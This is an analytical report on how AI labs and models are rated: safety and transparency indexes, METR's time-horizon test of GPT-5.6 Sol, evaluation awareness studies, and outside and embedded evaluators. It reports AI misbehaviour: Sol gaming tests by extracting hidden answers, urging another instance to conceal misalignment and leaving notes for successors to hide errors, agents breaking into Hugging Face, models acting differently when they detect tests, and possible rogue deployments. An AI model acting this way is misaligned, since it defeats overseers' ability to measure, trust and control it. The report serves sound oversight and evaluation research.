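Four companies fell and only Meta rose. Some of the changes are small. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the C+ boundary of 2.3, and the institute calls it a C+ in one place. The method also changed slightly between editions. The institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, to the current harms domain, and one expert joined the panel. xAI's fall is easier to explain, at least in the current harms domain, where reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images, including of minors.

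Over a longer period, the leaders have improved. In the first edition, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum account quoted in a DeepLearning.AI forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now each have a C, and Meta has a D+.

The panel's comments are often harsher than its grades. In risk assessment, where three companies got a C+, reviewers noted that no company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, on the flagship models the index covered. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

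### Stanford's transparency scores

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs a narrower rating. Its researchers check 100 indicators of openness, covering how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. In the first edition, in 2023, the top scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

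*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average score had dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the drop may come from a stricter test, since the team had added indicators and made several others harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM came first with 95 and the AI company Writer second with 72 (AIgazine, *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*). xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Neither shared anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

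A high score means a company has disclosed a lot, but the disclosures may be alarming. A company could gain points for publishing test results that show its model helps people make weapons.

### Scoring safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI. It used 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

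The scores are low partly because the companies were compared with industries that have managed danger for decades. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Reed and colleagues found a similar gap between typical and best practice in reports on biological tests.

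The weights have a large effect on such percentages. In one section of Anthropic's assessment, an item worth 85% of the section scored 90%, which contributes 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 points. The reported section score was 77%, which could have been rounded from anything between 76.5 and 77.5. The remaining 15% of the section therefore added at most one point out of a possible 15, so Anthropic scored less than 7% on it, and possibly zero.

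If the score on the lighter part was zero, equal weights would have given a section score of 45%, and reversed weights 13.5%, with no change to Anthropic's framework. The heavier item may well deserve its 85% weight, but a reader who sees only "77%" would not guess that the company had scored almost nothing on part of the section.

The total score also depends on the weight given to each area. The best existing practices would earn 75% for governance, 54% for treating risks, 47% for identifying them and 39% for analysing them. These figures average 54%, which suggests that the four areas count equally. If governance counted for half and the others for a sixth each, the total would be 61%.

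Stelling and colleagues publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a weight can recalculate the results with a different one. Readers of the AI Safety Index can change the weights of the domains but not of the indicators within each domain, because each expert weighs those privately.

### Silence and good paperwork

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The index also omits some important subjects. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their models against theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

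In the evidence on outside testing that reviewers used for the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company that had commissioned tests without reporting them would get the same entry. xAI's entry came from its own survey answer. The company said that outsiders had tested its model, in one case for more than five weeks, but it did not name them, so nobody could ask them what they had found. xAI did not answer the next survey, and reviewers had less evidence.

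Refusing to answer also lowers a company's grade directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. This gives companies a reason to respond, but it means part of the grade measures cooperation with the rater.

Mistral may have placed last partly because it discloses little. If it has filed a safety framework with the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice, the panel could not have seen it. Chinese companies have less reason to publish voluntary policies because they work under binding rules and government standards, so the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The experts still disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

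Good documents can also raise a company's grade more than they should. Reviewers credited Anthropic with external reviews of its risk reports, although its policy requires them only in narrow circumstances. They also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies, but they could see this only because journalists and former employees had made the cases public.

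Some failures go unnoticed by both raters and companies. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in July, a month before it disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. Later in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's tests. The indicators in that domain cover what a company tests for and who checks the results, but not whether it can contain a model during a test.

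### Where the raters disagree

Anthropic comes first in both the AI Safety Index and the SaferAI paper. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied. Its panel did give its own grades, which were far more generous. It gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34%. The two assessed different versions, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. But reviewers criticised the rewrite for weakening the promise to pause, so it does not obviously explain the higher mark. More likely, the panel and SaferAI had different ideas of what makes a good framework.

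Anthropic and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum are in the middle of Stanford's ranking. Anthropic's position may be partly because it did not write its own report, since a company that does can add facts that outsiders would not find. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and six whose reports the Stanford team had to compile. Those three companies also ended up in the middle, so who wrote the report cannot be the whole explanation.

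The ratings differ mainly in what they reward. Stanford gives credit for openness about data, computing power and the effects of models on society, which is little evidence of protection against catastrophe. IBM could therefore score 95. The AI Safety Index does not grade IBM because it covers companies with the most capable models. xAI does badly in both ratings, so its low standing depends less on the choice of method.

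### What the raters want and what the companies object to

In 2024 Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said the purpose of the AI Safety Index was "not to shame anybody". The institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" to counter commercial incentives. Stanford's team wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that it wanted to encourage companies to share more information and to ground the debate about AI in data. Stelling and colleagues also hope to show what is feasible, since a company can hardly call a practice impossible if a competitor has adopted it.

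Mistral objects that the AI Safety Index penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company argues that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Some indicators do favour closed models. One is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is hard to stop once they have the model. But an open developer can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

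Another objection concerns the judges. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and several panel members share its concerns. These views affect the criteria as well as the grades. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could run excellent tests and still oppose such a ban. A reader who rejects the institute's view of existential risk can disregard the existential-risk domain without changing the order of the top four companies.

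### Whether ratings change conduct

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said that more than half of them now take part, when at first there was little or no interest. This is evidence that companies care about the grade, but not that they have become safer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies were participating in December, the same number as in July.

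Meta is the most plausible example of a company responding to pressure. It received a failing grade in 2024 and has since published a more detailed safety framework. However, laws in California and the EU began to require frameworks during the same period, and the institute links the new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines.

There is also evidence that reputational pressure is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The index criticised them for this, but Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low transparency score but have little incentive to lead. If so, a rating may bring the worst companies closer to the average without improving the best ones.

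### What a grade says about one model

A company grade cannot justify releasing a particular model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Anthropic would have the same C+ whether the model it was about to release was safe or dangerous, so the grade is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

Averaging can also hide a serious failure. A company with a B in five domains and an F in risk assessment would score 2.5, a C+, the same grade as the current leader, with good whistleblowing rules and open documentation making up for the lack of safety tests. In a release decision, strength in one area often cannot compensate for weakness in another, because a single missing safeguard may be enough for a catastrophe.

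Suppose a regulator nevertheless required a C for release. Under the July grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could release anything, while Z.ai could not release even a harmless model. Companies would also have a strong reason to improve the documents that raters read, whether or not their practices changed. The evidence would often be out of date, since the panel saw nothing after 3 June and the next edition might be months away.

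A grade is more useful for deciding how far to trust the rest of a company's evidence. If employees can report problems safely and outsiders can publish what they find, people are more likely to discover that a system card is misleading. A regulator with few staff could use low grades to choose which companies' reports to examine first. It would still have to examine reports from the top-graded companies, because METR found an unsupported conclusion in a report from the company with the highest grade.

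## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: three scores from one evaluation

Readers can learn almost nothing from a company's grade about the particular model it wants to release. A test of the model itself should be better evidence, but the score can depend heavily on how the tester counts the model's attempts. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that it could complete software tasks of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

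### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task, and the model usually takes much less time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work.

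METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. When several people succeed, it uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The model then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

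Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability *p* that a model completes a task of length *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 4-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a 1-hour task (1 / 1.25) and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task (1 / 5). Its 80% time horizon is therefore 1 hour. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

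A model with a 4-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 4 hours. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to treat the human times as those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. Horizons also vary between fields. In a post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

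### Three ways to count cheating

For METR, cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It published three estimates:

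| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these scores a robust measurement. The highest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is almost six years of full-time work.

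Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 16-hour task. It cheats in four of them. Without cheating, it succeeds three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards the four cheating attempts (three out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. On this task alone, the model's horizon could be below, at or above 16 hours, depending on the rule.

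The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable because the model was supposed to solve the task without cheating and did not. It also keeps the score comparable with earlier models' scores. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly.

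Discarding the attempts avoids that mistake by treating them as no evidence either way. This would work well if Sol had cheated equally often on every task, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

There is also a case for counting cheating as success, because someone worried about dangerous abilities wants to know what a model can achieve, whether or not it obeys the rules, and breaking into a hidden file is itself a relevant skill. However, the human times measure how long people take to do the work properly, so a model that copies the answer to a 20-hour task from a file has not shown that it can do 20 hours of work.

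Under all three rules, METR counts any cheating it fails to detect as an ordinary success. Other developers' scores have the same problem, usually with less effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that better detection found three more instances of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, which lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Sol's cheating mattered far more because it was frequent and affected the kinds of tasks METR had few of.

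### Too few long tasks

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports human times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours come from extending the curve beyond the data. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

When a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends on details that should hardly matter. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates it as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improves the model's results, yet the estimate drops to 9 hours. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve can fall more steeply, and the suite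 has no very long tasks to constrain it at the other end. Leaving out the public tasks reduces the original estimate to about 7 hours, almost entirely because it removes a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did well.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value, so a task listed at 16 hours might take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The longest listed times are especially likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

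In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon represent equal gains in ability. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves, which allow for this, predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They warn that tasks longer than the current ones may not follow the same pattern. METR could narrow its intervals by adding longer tasks, but it would have to check again how much improvement a doubling of the horizon represents.

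### A release rule at 40 hours

Suppose a regulator allowed the release of any model with a horizon below 40 hours. Sol would qualify if cheating counted as failure, but not under either of the other scoring rules. The regulator's choice of rule would therefore determine whether Sol could be released, even though all three rules score the same behaviour.

Requiring the whole confidence interval to be below 40 hours would not solve the problem, because the interval under METR's usual rule ends at 40 hours. Even the estimate most favourable to release would be borderline. A lower threshold might not give a clear answer either. With a threshold of 8 hours, which is well within the range of the tasks, Sol's estimate under the usual rule would be too high, but its interval would include values above and below the threshold.

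METR's usual rule would also reward cheating, because cheating lowers the score and a lower score makes a model more likely to pass. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer or tester could change the result without changing the model's abilities. The regulator could prevent some of this by fixing the scoring rule and the prompts in advance, but it still would not know whether Sol's true horizon was closer to 11 hours or 270. METR found that horizons have doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and at that pace the gap represents about 20 months of progress.

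### What METR concluded about Sol

METR still assessed the danger, and did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. This evidence also has weaknesses, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a long-term trend is a poor way to identify a model that departs from it.

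METR focused on what Sol could do because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. OpenAI also told METR about incidents of bad behaviour, including attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. It credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use and not training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Training a model to produce acceptable reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

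METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, and METR says a traditional test before release cannot do it. OpenAI's monitoring also became less reassuring in July, when the company learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. However, that attack took place during an evaluation, and METR had praised the monitoring of internal deployments.

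OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness creates a different problem, because a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers, or hide what it can do. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered that model safe, but said the company urgently needed more realistic test scenarios.

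The problem seems to have stopped an outside evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the model before release, and Anthropic's system card has a section on its work. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the card, Apollo could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested. Apollo's work should therefore not count as evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe or dangerous. A reader who saw only that Apollo had tested the model and raised no alarm could easily conclude, wrongly, that the tests had shown it was safe.

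Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 scored better than its predecessor on a measure of how often it talked about being tested, but that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but he predicts that later models will recognise tests better and talk about it less.

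In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that studies how AI models behave, published *User awareness in frontier models*, an experiment on a related ability by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The experiment varied the user identity given to the model, using 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. Claude received the user's name, email address and profession through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests. Each identity was tested on the same items, about 100 of each kind, and the right response did not depend on who was asking.

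Most of the average differences were small. When talking with well-known AI figures rather than ordinary users, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said in the dilemmas. It was also 1.5 points less confident about solving hard problems, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests from both groups equally often.

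Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, as the user, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in the dilemmas in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

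In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned being in a test in just 1.5% of the trials examined and the user's identity in 0.84%, although only summaries of its reasoning were available. In the wider comparison, an older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of cases, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. This fits Mowshowitz's prediction, and testers who look for signs of awareness in a model's reasoning will miss more cases of it.

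The experiment mostly measured stated confidence, grades and tone rather than performance on critical tasks, so it does not show that models hide dangerous abilities. In a pilot, the effect did not appear on some more objective tasks, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating. Recognising a user is also different from recognising a test. But many safety tests use invented people and companies, and a model that responds differently to real ones may behave differently after release.

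Models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour in the same direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied the open model Qwen3-32B and distinguished between its reasoning about a test of its abilities and its reasoning about a test of its limits. Reasoning about a test of its abilities predicted a rate of compliance with requests that was 24 to 46 percentage points higher. Testers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to the score.

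### Why scores are still worth having

Errors in individual scores affect a trend less. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, they raise every model's horizon, so the growth rate changes less than any single estimate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, models following that trend would reach any given level only about 23 months later than estimated.

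The growth rate depends somewhat on the tasks. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from 1 to 4 hours, where the best models of 2025 scored, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A company could therefore have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that this made individual measurements noisy but was a weak argument against six years of exponential growth, which other datasets also showed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

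Outsiders can also check how METR gets from results to scores, because it publishes its data and analysis code. That let Nguyen and Fithian propose better curves without METR's help. In March, METR corrected a mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Nobody outside Anthropic could have reanalysed its survey of 16 employees in this way.

Scores are more useful for raising concern about a model than for clearing it. If a model completes long tasks honestly, it has the ability, whereas a failure could be due to weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance or a faulty task. Clearing a model also requires an estimate of how likely a low-scoring model is to be dangerous. A low score can still help when other evidence points the same way. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The result fit the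 trend, and METR combined it with its earlier work on GPT-5 to judge the newer model a low-risk improvement.

The regulator could use a 4-hour threshold to trigger a closer investigation instead of a 40-hour threshold to permit release. Sol would have exceeded 4 hours under all three scoring rules, and both published intervals lie entirely above it. Claude Opus 4.6 would have exceeded it too, so these investigations would soon become routine for leading models. But an unnecessary investigation, which takes the developer's time and money, would do less harm than a false clearance that put a dangerous model into use. The investigators could also look into Sol's cheating, which lowers its score under METR's usual rule.

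## METR's Frontier Risk Report and the evaluators placed inside AI companies

METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside OpenAI, said that no traditional test before release could rule out a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour. To look for hidden misbehaviour, an evaluator needs access to training records, monitoring logs and people to question. During 2026, METR and several other organisations obtained some of this access. METR began with a joint report on four companies. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff.

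### One outside report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot for a recurring risk report written by an outsider. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

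METR examined whether these agents could have started a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as the IAPS guide to reports on internal use does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. To judge means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

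To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

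METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it going if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

For misalignment risk, METR considers periodically assessing a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its release. An internal agent can cause harm before any release, and the risk can change with the company's monitoring even if the model stays the same. But a company-wide assessment does not show whether a particular model should be released. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which of the four had the weakest protections.

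### The weaknesses METR listed

METR told its supporters that the project was broad enough for it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. But the report has a long footnote of caveats about the process, which METR says it did not design to provide robust accountability.

Any company could leave the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with alarming evidence would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may be a favourable sample.

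The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It removed a number of details that supported its main claims and did not mark the gaps. Anthropic's policy is stricter and requires the company to disclose every redaction in its own risk reports.

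METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that this influenced the pilot. It was one reason for the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not particularly relevant to its core assessment. A careful author might have cut those claims anyway, but METR may have had less reason to cut similar claims that flattered the companies.

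METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. A commenter on METR's post raised a deeper problem, that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. As long as participation is voluntary, better terms can reduce this imbalance but not remove it.

The lack of a veto was still an improvement on the terms of METR's May review for Anthropic, but METR did not yet have such terms for all its work. In June, OpenAI could still block some of METR's conclusions about Sol.

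### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, examine its internal records of the attack. On 28 July METR published a post on the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators, two METR employees and one researcher from the other organisation, at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, but they still had only six days in total.

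Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that when many agents work together, researchers lack good ways to oversee them or to understand what they are doing and why.

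Because of these limits, the investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of what they did not do. A researcher can open and check a message in which an analysis agent says another agent plans a break-in, but mostly has to trust a report that thousands of other messages contain nothing of interest.

METR and Redwood also took part in a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used an OpenAI device that never left the premises. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

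OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. METR had been able to flag important redactions by OpenAI in the spring pilot. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside testing used to focus on the period just before a release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of several dangerous abilities and tendencies, including long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

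Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also interfere with the training of its successor long before any customer uses it. Much of the risk depends on company practices, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff react to warning signs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

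A test of the finished model can miss problems that appeared during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator with the training records could look for such notes directly, while one with only the finished model would see the behaviour only if it reappeared in a test.

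In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

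OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House accord.

### The terms compared

The terms in the table come from Reuters' account of METR's work at Anthropic, the announcements by Apollo and Transluce, press coverage, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Not given" means none of these sources states the term.

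| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | Scope | Access to employees | Redaction | Right to publish | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six | Not given | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Yes, with no veto | Not given |
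| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Only employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Not given |
| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, by preliminary agreement | Not given | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction | Not given |
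| Transluce at OpenAI | Not given | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Only researchers OpenAI has approved | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, but nothing about internal-only models | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Not given | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not given | Confidential information | Yes, as the work progresses | Not given |

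METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Its six employees there have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. The new agreement limits Anthropic's control over publication to a right to redact, as METR had wanted after its May review.

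Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review. Evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers will get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, and Reuters reports that Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face.

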